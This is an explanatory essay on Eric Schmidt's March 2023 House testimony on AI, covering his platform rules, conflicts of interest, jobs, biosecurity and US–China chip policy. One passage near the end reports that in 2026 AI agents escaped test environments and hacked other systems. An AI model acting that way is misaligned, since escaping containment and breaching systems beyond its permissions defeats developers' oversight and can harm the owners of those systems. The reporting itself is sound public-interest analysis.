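# Eric Schmidt's March 2023 testimony to the House Oversight Committee on artificial intelligence

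## What was the hearing, and in what role did Schmidt speak?

On 8 March 2023 Eric Schmidt, chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011, testified before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives at a hearing titled "Advances in AI: Are We Ready For a Tech Revolution?" He spoke as chair of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit on technology and national security that he had founded in 2021. He told the members that the newest AI systems mark a break in human history, that competition with China over them is a national emergency, and that the federal government was behind in adopting them. He also proposed three rules for online platforms.

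The subcommittee belongs to the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability and deals with cybersecurity, information technology and government innovation. This was its first hearing of the new Congress. Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, chaired it, and Gerald Connolly of Virginia was its senior Democrat. OpenAI had released ChatGPT about three months earlier. Mace read an opening statement that called for "a clear legal framework" to hold AI companies accountable, then said ChatGPT had written all of it. The official transcript, the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *Advances in AI* (2023), also records her remark that the Senate had held its own AI hearing that morning and "beat us by four hours". Thirteen members attended the 98-minute session, and each questioner had five minutes.

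Three other witnesses testified under oath alongside Schmidt. Aleksander Mądry, a computer scientist at MIT, argued that a handful of companies would own the models everyone else builds on, and that the government should not leave the direction of AI to them. Scott Crowder, a vice president at IBM, said that quantum computers would become another tool for improving AI and that US public investment in them was too small to keep up with China's. Merve Hickok, chair of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research organisation in Washington, answered no to the question in the hearing's title, saying the country lacked the necessary laws, public education and government expertise. She emphasised civil rights and new legislation more than the other three did. The House Committee on Oversight and Accountability lists her on its hearing page as the minority witness, meaning the Democrats chose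 her.

### The technology under discussion

Much of the AI in everyday use before 2022 sorted or scored existing data, as spam filters and bank fraud detectors do. Generative AI produces new text, images, audio or video. Schmidt (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt*, drew the same contrast, but added that the output is "indistinguishable from content created by humans". That criterion is too strict, because a system that writes clumsy prose is still generative.

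ChatGPT runs on a large language model. Developers build one by having it predict the next word, or piece of a word, throughout an enormous quantity of text. After each batch of predictions, software adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the correct continuation slightly more probable. With enough text, the model becomes able to continue almost any passage, and further training makes it good at answering questions. It writes by choosing a likely next word, adding it to the text and predicting again. Schmidt summarized this for the members, saying that these systems began as predictors of the next word and that at very large scale they show abilities their makers had not expected.

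The adjusting is called training. Schmidt said building a very large model costs $100 million to $200 million. Using the finished model to answer a question is called inference, and each answer costs very little by comparison. The difference came up when Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, asked whether the size of the equipment kept AI away from criminals. Schmidt replied that it would not do so for long, because someone can put the trained model on a laptop and use it there.

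He was simplifying. A laptop can run a small model if its owner has the model file. The largest models needed data-centre hardware, and OpenAI kept the model behind ChatGPT on servers it controlled, so a criminal could use that model only through OpenAI's service.

### Which words are Schmidt's

Anyone quoting this testimony has to check who wrote the sentence. The written statement is five pages long, and Schmidt composed roughly half of it. Near the end of his own text he explains that he asked ChatGPT for a 1,000-word opening statement "in the voice of former Google CEO Eric Schmidt". The result, about 700 words in italics, fills most of the remaining pages. He states plainly that he did not draft it, and calls it "mostly – though not perfectly – accurate" without identifying the errors. (One is easy to spot: ChatGPT addressed the statement to a "Chairman", while Schmidt's own greeting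 is to Chairwoman Mace.)

The italic pages, which ChatGPT wrote, contain policy proposals that are not evidence of what Schmidt wanted. ChatGPT wrote that outsiders should be able to inspect the algorithms and training data behind generative AI, that the technology should be subject to "appropriate regulation and oversight", and that government, industry and civil society should develop ethical and regulatory frameworks. The call for open algorithms is the easiest to misattribute because one of Schmidt's own three rules sounds similar. His rule concerns how a platform promotes and chooses content for its users, whereas ChatGPT's proposal concerns how developers build generative models and would expose much more of their work.

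Schmidt gave a separate five-minute oral statement, with a different emphasis, instead of reading either half of his written testimony aloud. The word "China" does not appear in the five written pages, but he told the members that China was his "primary focus". He used the phrase "national emergency" later, in reply to a question from Connolly. Most of his comments on jobs, the military, government hiring and European regulation also came in answers to members. The platform rules are the main proposal that appears in both the written testimony and the oral statement.

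The exact wording of answers given on the spot should not be given too much weight, especially since the transcript contains errors. Mądry's name is spelled "Mafdry" throughout. Schmidt proposes a "trading academy" for digital skills, where he must have meant a training academy, and announces "a new epic in human experience", where he almost certainly meant an epoch.

He also submitted four documents for the committee to consider:

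- the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (March 2021);
- SCSP's *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness* (September 2022);
- his own *Foreign Affairs* essay *Innovation Power* (February 2023);
- *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*, which he wrote with Henry Kissinger and Daniel Huttenlocher for the *Wall Street Journal* (March 2023).

All four came from Schmidt or a body he led. They add detail to positions he only outlined at the hearing, but they are not independent support for those positions.

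After a hearing, members may send witnesses written questions, known as questions for the record. The index to the printed hearing lists one set to Schmidt from Mace and another from Connolly. The volume does not include his answers.

### From a federal commission to a private project

The first of those documents came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary federal body set up in 2018 to advise Congress and the president on AI and national security. Schmidt had chaired the 15-member commission. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair, and the industry members included Andy Jassy of Amazon Web Services, Safra Catz of Oracle and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. The commission's final report warned that the United States was not prepared to compete with China in AI, and recommended raising federal spending on non-defense AI research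 to $32 billion a year by 2026. At the hearing, Stephen Lynch, a Massachusetts Democrat, remembered the report as "like 800 pages" and joked that its thickness had defended it against being read.

The commission closed on 1 October 2021, and Schmidt launched SCSP four days later. According to SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021), the new body would make recommendations to strengthen "America's long-term global competitiveness". Its brief was wider than the commission's and included other emerging technologies, the economy and society. Work joined SCSP's board. The SCSP team page shows that the commission's executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, became chief executive, its chief of staff became chief operating officer, and its general counsel became legal director. Several of the commission's legislative and research staff also joined SCSP.

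Schmidt's family foundation, the Eric & Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, funds SCSP, as the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) pointed out in 2022. EPIC, a civil liberties group, called SCSP a "privatized version" of the commission. EPIC was not a neutral observer, having sued the NSCAI for its records, but the description fits the staff list. In that lawsuit, a federal court ruled in 2020 that the law on federal advisory committees required the commission to hold open meetings and release documents, a duty that SCSP does not have as a private nonprofit.

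Schmidt testified "as Chair of the Special Competitive Studies Project", an organisation that he had founded and his family's foundation funded. He no longer spoke for Google and had no mandate from Congress on AI, though he told the members that he was serving on a commission on bioterrorism that they had created.

Schmidt probably still chairs SCSP in late 2026, but the evidence is thin. *Big AI isn't just lobbying Washington—it's joining it* (Goldman, 2025), a *Fortune* newsletter from June 2025, describes him as cofounder and chair, and SCSP's undated team page also lists him as chair. However, *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源* (IT之家, 2026), a June 2026 article on a Chinese technology site, describes him as the former chair while reporting on a talk he gave at SCSP's exposition. The article gives no date or reason for a departure, and its wording may simply be loose.

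### His investments and the criticism of them

House rules require witnesses from outside government to disclose certain interests. Schmidt filed a *Witness Disclosure Requirement* form with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party ten weeks after the March hearing. He reported "numerous investments", some held passively through funds that others manage. He also wrote that he was a director, officer or adviser of companies "in a wide variety of industries", and named four: Hillspire, his family office; SandboxAQ, which works on AI and quantum technology; Civis Analytics, a data firm; and Rebellion Defense, which makes military software.

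On the same form, Schmidt answered "None" to the question about federal grants and contracts. The question covers only the witness and the organisation he represents, here SCSP, so he did not have to list any government contracts held by a company such as Rebellion Defense.

Those contracts were already a subject of dispute. In October 2022 the news outlets CNBC and Protocol reported on Schmidt's AI investments during his years as a government adviser, when he chaired the NSCAI and the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory panel. That December Senator Elizabeth Warren (2022), a Massachusetts Democrat, summarised their findings in a letter to the defense secretary, Lloyd Austin. Schmidt and his business partners had invested more than $2 billion in AI-focused companies. His venture capital firm, Innovation Endeavors, had invested in Rebellion Defense, which the Air Force selected for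 contracts worth up to $950 million, and in Duality Technologies, which won contracts from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, while Schmidt chaired the NSCAI. He had also personally invested in Beacon, a company that uses AI to manage freight.

Warren called this "a clear conflict of interest" because the commission recommended more federal money for AI, and some of that money could reach companies in which its chair had a stake. She added that members of such boards count as special government employees, and that criminal law bars them from taking part "personally and substantially" in particular matters that affect their own finances. She did not accuse Schmidt of breaking that law, and a general recommendation to spend more on AI may not count as a particular matter. She sent the Pentagon ten questions, including whether it had given Schmidt any ethics waivers and whether it had known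 about Beacon.

In her letter, Warren acknowledged that Schmidt had disclosed the Beacon investment to the government, though the public had not known about it. The disclosure answers only part of the complaint, because an adviser can disclose an investment and still stand to profit from his advice. The Tech Transparency Project made a similar case about the 2022 law subsidising American chip production. In *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act*, the watchdog group argued that Schmidt had helped shape the law and that his network of investments could gain from it directly.

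Schmidt was later accused of having ties to China's AI industry. In *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*, the Tech Transparency Project cited a $17 million investment that his private foundation made in a fund in 2019, while he was chairing the NSCAI and warning about Chinese AI. A spokesperson for Hillhouse, the firm behind the fund, told Quartz that the portfolio in question holds no Chinese AI companies. This charge is weaker than the one about American defence contractors, because Warren could name the companies and contracts involved in that one.

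None of this came up at the March hearing. Mace introduced Schmidt as a technologist, entrepreneur and philanthropist, and no member asked about his investments. In his written testimony, he attributed his views partly to his "time in the private sector", wording that suggests he had left it. When speaking, he described himself in passing as "a person who is associated with a number of" technology companies, and a few minutes later he thanked the members, "on behalf of the whole industry", for supporting the CHIPS Act.

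## What did he say about generative AI, and what guardrails did he propose?

Schmidt told the members that in 50 years of work on computing he had never seen anything happen so fast. He first cited ChatGPT reaching a million users in five days. That figure is correct, since OpenAI launched the service on 30 November 2022 and its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the millionth user on 5 December. But those users had signed up for a free product, so the figure is better evidence of curiosity than of usefulness. Schmidt also expected competitors "in the next month or two". Six days after the hearing, OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released its first Claude model. Google opened its chatbot Bard a week later.

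Schmidt put the cost of a very large model at $100 million to $200 million, which fits the biggest systems of the time. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in April 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million.

Schmidt said that models of that size "appear to have emergent properties". Researchers use the phrase for abilities that small models lack and larger models of the same design show, such as arithmetic with long numbers. They disagree about how sudden the change is. Later that spring, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford argued that many of the jumps result from how the tests are scored. If a test accepts a five-digit answer only when every digit is correct, a small model that gets each digit right half the time will score about 3%, and a larger one that gets each digit right 90% of the time will score about 59%. Steady improvement on single digits can therefore look like a sudden jump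 in the test score. The larger model is still much better at arithmetic, so Schmidt's "appear to" was about right.

He also said that the models have a "capability overhang", which he explained as "we don't know exactly what they know". The term usually means the gap between what an existing system can do and what people have so far got it to do. In 2022, for example, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added an instruction to think step by step to a set of arithmetic problems, and a model's score rose from 18% to 79% with no retraining. A developer can therefore release a model without knowing everything it can do. Schmidt also told the members that the models know "an awful lot of things that are wrong".

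He forecast that within a few years AI would generate "a great deal of the content that we consume". He gave no percentage, so nobody can score the forecast exactly, but the direction was correct. By May 2026 the Carnegie Endowment was introducing a podcast by Bateman and Pickles (2026), *Can This Orb Kill AI Bots?*, with the remark that AI-powered bots and "slop", meaning low-grade machine-made content, "are everywhere now". (Pickles works for a company that scans eyeballs to prove that a user is human, so he has a commercial interest in the problem.)

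### Jobs and wages

William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked which jobs AI would create and which it would threaten. Schmidt did not give a list. He said he had spent 20 years hearing that technology would destroy jobs, yet the country now had a huge shortage of workers, above all truck drivers, whom automation was supposed to replace. He expected the shortage to last about another 20 years. He also said a "digital partner" raises a worker's wage because jobs done with a computer pay more. When Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, cited layoffs at Alphabet and Microsoft, he told her AI would bring "higher incomes, higher jobs".

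The wage argument is weak. Jobs done with computers pay more, but this may be because employers give computers to people who already earn more. John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke made this point in 1997 with German data showing a similar wage premium for workers who used pencils. The truck driver example also proves little, because language models do office work.

Early evidence on employment is mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford studied American payroll records in 2025. They found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed work. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, using Danish records on 25,000 workers, found no measurable effect of chatbots on earnings or hours. Neither result refutes Schmidt's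 claim, which was about the average over two decades, and both studies predate the much more capable models of 2026. The American study suggests that people starting their careers may be harmed while others gain, which Schmidt did not discuss. He may have had doubts of his own, as Android Authority reported later in 2023 that he was worried about massive job losses.

### The three platform rules

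In his written statement, Schmidt introduced his rules as "three things we all agree needs to be done", although the other witnesses had not endorsed them. That version differs significantly from the one in the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's transcript.

| Rule | In writing | Aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of content | Platforms can establish where the content they publish came from | Platforms know where it came from and can also tell the user |
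| Identity of users | Platforms know "who specifically" is behind each personal or organisational profile | Platforms have "some notion" of who users are, and may keep it from other users |
| Algorithms | Sites publish their algorithms for promoting and choosing content, and answer for following them | Systems publish how their algorithms work, and someone holds them to it |

All three apply to platforms, the sites where people post and read, not to the companies that build AI models. Schmidt did not say how big a platform had to be for the rules to apply, which agency would enforce them or what the penalty would be.

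#### Where content comes from

The first rule is aimed at misinformation, and he mentioned "Russian actors" in particular. He gave a fuller design that December in *Eric Schmidt has a 6-point plan for fighting election misinformation* (Schmidt, 2023). He proposed attaching a time stamp and an encrypted, unremovable internet address to content, so that platforms could trace bad feeds and demote or ban them. He conceded that virtual private networks, which hide a user's address, would make this harder. The design would also reduce privacy, since it creates a trail for honest users too. Tracing the origin of content would not show whether it is true, since a real video can carry a false caption.

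Some researchers doubted that the harm was new. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media* asked whether generative AI gave bad actors new abilities or only cut their costs, since experts had long been able to fake images with Photoshop. Lower costs can still cause harm if the problem is the volume of fakes.

Of the three rules, this one has had the most new legislation since the hearing. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. It requires companies that provide generative systems to mark the output so that software can detect it, and companies that use them to disclose deepfakes and some machine-written text. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the law covers foreign companies whose AI output people use in the EU, according to *EU AI Act* (2026), a summary by the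 law firm Cooley. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marking, according to DLA Piper's *Deployer obligations under the AI Act*. These duties fall mainly on the makers and users of AI, whereas Schmidt wanted platforms to trace all content, including what people write themselves.

California's rules come closer to what Schmidt proposed. Since 2 August 2026, large AI providers there have had to embed a hidden disclosure in generated images, video and audio, let users add a visible one, and offer a free detection tool, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). These requirements do not cover text. From 1 January 2027, the state will also require large online platforms to detect origin data embedded in the content they distribute and show it to users, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California AI Transparency Act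 including design requirements for large online platforms*. This is almost what Schmidt asked for in his spoken testimony, although platforms cannot detect data that someone has removed.

#### Who the users are

Schmidt had held this view since at least August 2010, when he still ran Google. He told a conference that month that the only way to manage online threats was "true transparency and no anonymity", and called for a verified name service, as Beavis reported in *Schmidt*, an article for TechRadar. At the hearing, he said that true anonymity would allow "nation-state attacks".

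Even the milder version he gave orally would end users' anonymity towards the platform. A whistleblower could post under a false name, but the company would hold the real one, and a court, a hostile government or a hacker might obtain it. South Korea began requiring large websites to verify their users' identities in 2007. Hackers took the data of about 35 million people from one company in 2011, and the Constitutional Court struck the law down in 2012. An American version would also face First Amendment objections, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1995 that the amendment protects anonymous political leaflets.

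He later moved towards the narrower aim of telling people from machines. In June 2023 he said that social media should allow "free speech for humans, not computers", according to Fox Business' *Ex-Google CEO says 2024 elections 'will be a mess' because of AI*. By December he was writing that verification "doesn't mean divulging identities", and compared it to Uber, which checks its drivers so that passengers can trust them. The comparison does not quite support him, because Uber does know who its drivers are. If bots are the problem, a platform only needs to know that an account belongs to a person, so it does not need to know "who specifically" that person is.

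In May 2023 he and the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt published an essay in *The Atlantic* whose first proposed reform was authenticating all users, including bots. Haidt's newsletter published a reply, *Why Haidt and Schmidt’s Proposed Social Media Reforms Are Insufficient*, which recommended focusing on accountability instead of identity.

China's 2017 cybersecurity law already requires online services to collect users' real identities while allowing users to show a pseudonym in public, which is very close to what Schmidt described in his spoken testimony. The similarity is awkward because he had asked the members to imagine technology "imbued with Chinese values".

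#### How the algorithms work

Schmidt did not tie the third rule to a particular harm. Ranking software decides what people see, so the rule is probably aimed at platforms that promote divisive or false material while claiming to do something else. The second half of the rule, which holds a company to its published description, is more useful than the first. American law already partly does this, since the Federal Trade Commission can act against firms that deceive consumers about their products.

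If a platform publishes a detailed description of how it ranks posts, spammers can use it to game the ranking, but a description simple enough to read may reveal little. Twitter published much of its recommendation code three weeks after the hearing, but left out the data and trained models that outsiders would need to reproduce its results. Speaking of AI in general, Schmidt told Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, that "we still don't understand exactly how these algorithms work". If a platform uses such a system to rank posts, publishing every number in it could still explain very little about the ranking.

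The EU had passed a limited version of this rule before he testified. Its Digital Services Act, which has applied to most platforms since February 2024, requires them to state the main parameters of their recommendation systems in their terms of service. China has required platforms to publicise the basic principles behind their systems since 2022.

### Misuse on a laptop

In his answer to Burlison about trained models on laptops, Schmidt said he expected terrorists to begin using the technology, and that "all you need is a computer or a phone to do your evil acts". His three rules would not cover a terrorist running a model on a laptop unless he later posted the results, because that use involves no publishing, user account or ranking algorithm.

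California's law also covers websites that offer models for download. From January 2027, such a site must not knowingly offer a generative system that fails to place the required disclosures (Mayer Brown, 2025). But labelling generated pictures does not prevent a model from providing instructions for a weapon. Schmidt told Tim Burchett, a Tennessee Republican, that his own remedy was to stay ahead by "building powerful defensive systems". He had considered a secret, Manhattan Project-style effort but rejected it because the knowledge was spreading too quickly.

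Schmidt singled out biological misuse. He told Connolly that AI could generate good things in biology "but also lots of bad viruses". He cited no evidence, and little was publicly available at the time. The best test so far came three years later. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

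Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. The models often produced wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

That is only partly reassuring. The trial had nine successes in all, too few to detect a moderate effect, and the AI group got further on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. They tested novices doing bench work with models from mid-2025, so the trial has no bearing on whether AI could help an expert design a new virus, which Schmidt may have meant when he spoke of generating viruses.

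AI companies now set thresholds for this risk. In its September 2026 system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower of two thresholds, which concerns help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. In November, the company judged that the later Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. The filters that a company adds at such a threshold usually run on its own servers, so they would not restrain a similar model that someone had downloaded, which was Schmidt's point to Burlison.

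### Who should set the limits

Mace asked how to make AI safe without stifling innovation. Schmidt replied that American scientists, companies and government would invent the future and get "something pretty close to what we want", after which "you guys can work on the edges where you have misuse". In the meantime, he said, government's main job was to fund basic research and let in skilled foreigners. He did not want to slow down, because of China. His argument assumes that what companies want to build is roughly what the public wants, and that Congress can fix the exceptions afterwards.

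Mądry disputed the first. He said the systems social media companies had built to decide what people see were neither transparent nor aligned with society's goals. He feared the same from generative models whose makers "just maximize the profit". He was wary of rushed regulation too, and wanted the government to begin by asking companies what objectives their algorithms are designed to meet and how anyone would know whether they meet them. That goes further than Schmidt's third rule because it would give the public some say in the objectives.

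Hickok (2023) rejected the second assumption. In *Testimony and Statement for the Record*, she warned that "waiting until harms emerge may be too late" and asked Congress for legislation to limit algorithmic bias and hold companies accountable. Many of her examples concerned decisions about people, such as a refused loan, a rejected job application, or an arrest after a false face match. None of Schmidt's rules would help in those cases, because no platform is involved. This seems to me the most serious omission in his proposals.

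Connolly objected that Congress had barely regulated social media, and he "wouldn't bet the farm" on quick federal rules for AI. If he was right, a plan to let companies build first and have Congress deal with misuse later could mean a very long wait for those rules.

Schmidt also told Mace that people wrongly imagine AI as "what they see in the Terminator movies", and that developers were not working on such things and were unlikely to. Mądry was not too worried about that scenario either. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. These incidents were far less serious than the Terminator scenario, but they show that developers' intentions are not a sufficient guarantee of safety.

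In an NBC interview two months after the hearing, he went further and opposed "premature regulation". He preferred "an agreement among the key players" to avoid a race to the bottom, as Hetzner reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation*. Futurism quotes him as saying that "there's no one in the government who could get it right" and that no one outside the industry could understand what was possible. That view is hard to reconcile with his written testimony, which asked for decisions by "multidisciplinary experts – not just technologists".

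Schmidt also didn't hold consistently to what he said in the interview. That same month, Haidt wrote in *AI Will Soon Make Social Media Much More Harmful to Liberal Democracy* that he and Schmidt were both wary of heavy-handed regulation but saw market failures "that require some action from governments". Their list added legal liability for some platform decisions and a minimum age of 16 to the original three ideas. Mądry was among the engineers they thanked for discussing it with them.

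The case for an industry agreement is that companies know their systems best and can act faster than a legislature. But each company gains by breaking the agreement if the others comply. In July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, with no penalties for breaking them. Schmidt later raised the incentive problem himself. In remarks reported by MIT Sloan, he asked how anyone would get chief executives "driven by revenue" to "agree on anything".

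Schmidt was most dismissive about Europe. After Khanna complained of Europeans lecturing Americans about technology, Schmidt told him that Europe would "lead in regulation and, therefore, not lead in anything else". Connolly responded in his closing remarks that there might be things to learn from the Europeans, even if only what not to do. Hickok expected Europe to set the rules for the global industry because it was moving first.

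She was largely right about labelling. In August 2026 Anthropic, an American company, explained how it would mark text written by its Claude models as the EU duties took effect (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). But the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Schmidt offered no evidence that regulation held Europe back. In his remarks at MIT Sloan he gave a different reason, that Europe had invested deeply and patiently in physics, for example in the CERN particle accelerator, but had not done the same for AI.

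## Why did he call competition with China a national emergency?

China was Schmidt's main reason for opposing a slowdown in AI. Two weeks after the hearing, an open letter called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems. In early April he opposed the pause because "it will simply benefit China", Fortune (2023) reported.

He did not lay out the whole argument at once on 8 March. Pieced together from his opening statement and his answers to members, it runs as follows:

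1. AI will shape how people think, teach, entertain themselves and deal with one another.
2. An AI system carries the values of the society that builds it.
3. China has announced that it will be the dominant force in AI by 2030.
4. The United States leads, but is "not that far ahead".
5. The United States therefore has to win, and the government has to act now.

Schmidt told Connolly that competition with China was a national emergency because AI could transform so many fields, from biology to semiconductors, that the country had to "get our act together to win". He did not ask for the special legal powers that a president gains by formally declaring a national emergency, and most of his remedies would take years. No member disputed his view of China. Connolly told him "I couldn't agree with you more" and wanted an effort like the race to the moon.

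### The facts he cited

China's cabinet, the State Council, published its national AI plan in July 2017, nearly six years before the hearing, though Schmidt said it was "a couple of years ago". The plan set three goals: to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, to achieve major breakthroughs by 2025, and to become the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030, in the Stanford project DigiChina's translation. Schmidt's own phrase, "dominant force", was stronger, because a country can be the main centre of innovation without controlling what others use. But he was right that the aim was public, and the plan does call for civilian and military developers to share technology, which he also mentioned. An official target is evidence of what a country intends, but it doesn't show that the country can achieve it. China also aimed to make 70% of its own chips by 2025 and fell well short.

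Schmidt told Connolly that four or five American or British companies had extremely large language models, and that Baidu, the Chinese search company, had at least one. In December 2021 Baidu had announced ERNIE 3.0 Titan, which had 260 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, compared with 175 billion for OpenAI's GPT-3. However, a larger model was not necessarily a better one. Eight days after the hearing, Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, using recorded demonstrations, and the company's share price fell.

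Schmidt also said that the largest such model outside a corporation was at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He did not name it, but probably meant GLM-130B, which a Tsinghua group released in August 2022 with 130 billion parameters. The ranking is doubtful because BLOOM, which an international group of researchers had trained on a French public supercomputer a month earlier, had 176 billion, though a company, Hugging Face, coordinated that work. GLM-130B was not purely academic either, since Zhipu AI, a Tsinghua spin-off company, helped build it and supplied computing power. Schmidt's broader point is better supported, because a Chinese university group had built a model that matched or beat GPT-3 on a range of English tests, and anyone could download it.

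Schmidt's example of how China competes was synthetic biology, the engineering of living things to make products such as drugs and materials. He told Burchett that the field had started in the United States and was likely to be worth trillions of dollars, and that China had "maximized its investment" in it for both security and business. He gave no figures, and "maximized" is too vague to check. China did publish a five-year plan for its bioeconomy in 2022. In April 2025 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology gave a similar warning and asked Congress for at least $15 billion over five years, but Schmidt was one of its members.

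### Do the values of the builder matter?

Chinese law supports part of his claim about values. Since August 2023, generative AI services offered to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese chatbots commonly refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Users outside China can sometimes remove these restrictions from a model. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released a model from China's DeepSeek that Perplexity had retrained to answer such questions.

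The larger gap in the argument is that China leading in AI would not necessarily mean Americans learning from Chinese AI. American schools and companies would have to choose Chinese systems, and Congress could stop them. Schmidt's worry applies better to countries with no strong AI industry of their own. He later made this version of the argument himself, predicting in September 2025 that most of the world would adopt China's open models over America's closed ones, according to *'Major Geopolitical Issue'*. Anyone can download an open model and run it without paying its maker, which matters a great deal to a poor country.

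### How he proposed to win

Schmidt began with chips, telling Mace that the United States had given its leadership in chipmaking to Taiwan. He said the best remedy was to get the Taiwanese company TSMC and the South Korean company Samsung to build plants in America, "which has occurred". The CHIPS Act of August 2022 offered $39 billion in manufacturing subsidies for this purpose. Schmidt did not explain how the plants would help against China. The usual argument is that Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island, so plants elsewhere would limit the damage from a war or blockade.

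"Occurred" was premature, because TSMC was still building its first Arizona factory, which began volume production in late 2024, and Samsung had not finished its new one in Texas. Both companies had announced these projects before the act passed, though they expected subsidies. TSMC has since raised its planned American investment to $165 billion, but it introduces its newest manufacturing processes in Taiwan first.

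Schmidt wanted a shared national computing resource for researchers. A university cannot spend $100 million on one model, so its scientists depend on what companies let them use. In January 2023 a federal task force had proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on such a resource. The National Science Foundation opened a pilot a year later, combining government computers with contributions from companies, and in 2025 it began looking for an organisation to run a permanent centre. Congress did not pass a bill to establish the resource in law before its session ended, and members reintroduced it in 2025. The steps taken by then were far smaller than the task force had proposed.

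Schmidt also asked Congress to let in more highly skilled foreigners. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022 about 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. His plan to beat China therefore relied partly on researchers educated there. In September 2025, President Trump moved federal policy the other way by imposing a $100,000 fee on new applications for the H-1B visa, which many technology workers use.

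Schmidt wanted democratic allies to take part because "the West can do this together". Their participation matters most for export controls, since Dutch and Japanese companies make some of the machines that chip factories need. On the day he testified, the Dutch government announced that it would restrict exports of more of this equipment.

### Why he rejected a secret project

In his answer to Burchett, Schmidt ruled out gathering all the work in one place for a secret equivalent of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. He said that his commission had studied the idea, but that too many people around the world already had the knowledge.

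He gave Greene a similar answer when she asked how to keep China from stealing military AI. He said the research ideas were public and international, so "we can't prevent China from getting it", but restricting hardware was helpful. The transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, is an example. Google researchers published it in 2017, while Schmidt chaired Google's parent company, and any competent laboratory could then build one. But training a large model also takes thousands of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make.

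The distinction between public ideas and physical goods leaves out trade secrets and trained models. Companies were also beginning to share less. OpenAI, for example, withheld the size and design of GPT-4. Theft was also a risk. Schmidt told Burchett that he knew of no Chinese infiltration of American AI companies but that "you must assume" China had operatives nearly everywhere. In 2024 prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing designs for the company's AI computing systems, and said he had begun copying files in May 2022.

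In 2023 Schmidt thought a secret Manhattan Project for AI could not keep its knowledge from getting out, but by March 2025 he feared that rivals would see such a project and attack it. Nolan (2025) reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’* that Schmidt, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, and Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, had warned that this approach could backfire. Their paper argued that if the United States raced for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, China would sabotage the project, if necessary by attacking data centres.

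### What became of the chip controls

Schmidt praised both the Trump and Biden administrations for limiting China's access to hardware. The main rule, from October 2022, restricted sales to China of AI chips above a set performance level and of the tools for making advanced chips. The US government tightened the restrictions a year later and has since both loosened and tightened them.

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, the best chip of the company's previous generation. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing said the H200 was six times better than the best chip then available to China and far above the export limit. The speaker also said China did not plan to make a chip as good for two years. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai saw the May 2026 meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping as the start of a further shift in American export controls.

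On 19 November 2026 the United States closed a different gap, which had let Chinese companies train models on Nvidia chips they rented in overseas data centres. A new rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that month that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to these overseas chips.

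Schmidt himself had begun to doubt the controls. In May 2026, at the Washington "AI expo" described in the IT之家 article, he said the policy seemed to have worked but was "largely beginning to not work", according to the English captions in sozai.app's *Dr. Eric Schmidt*. DeepSeek had just released its V4 model, and he said Chinese engineers were using software to get round the limits of Huawei's slower Ascend chips. The host introduced him as SCSP's chair, which makes it more likely that he still held the post.

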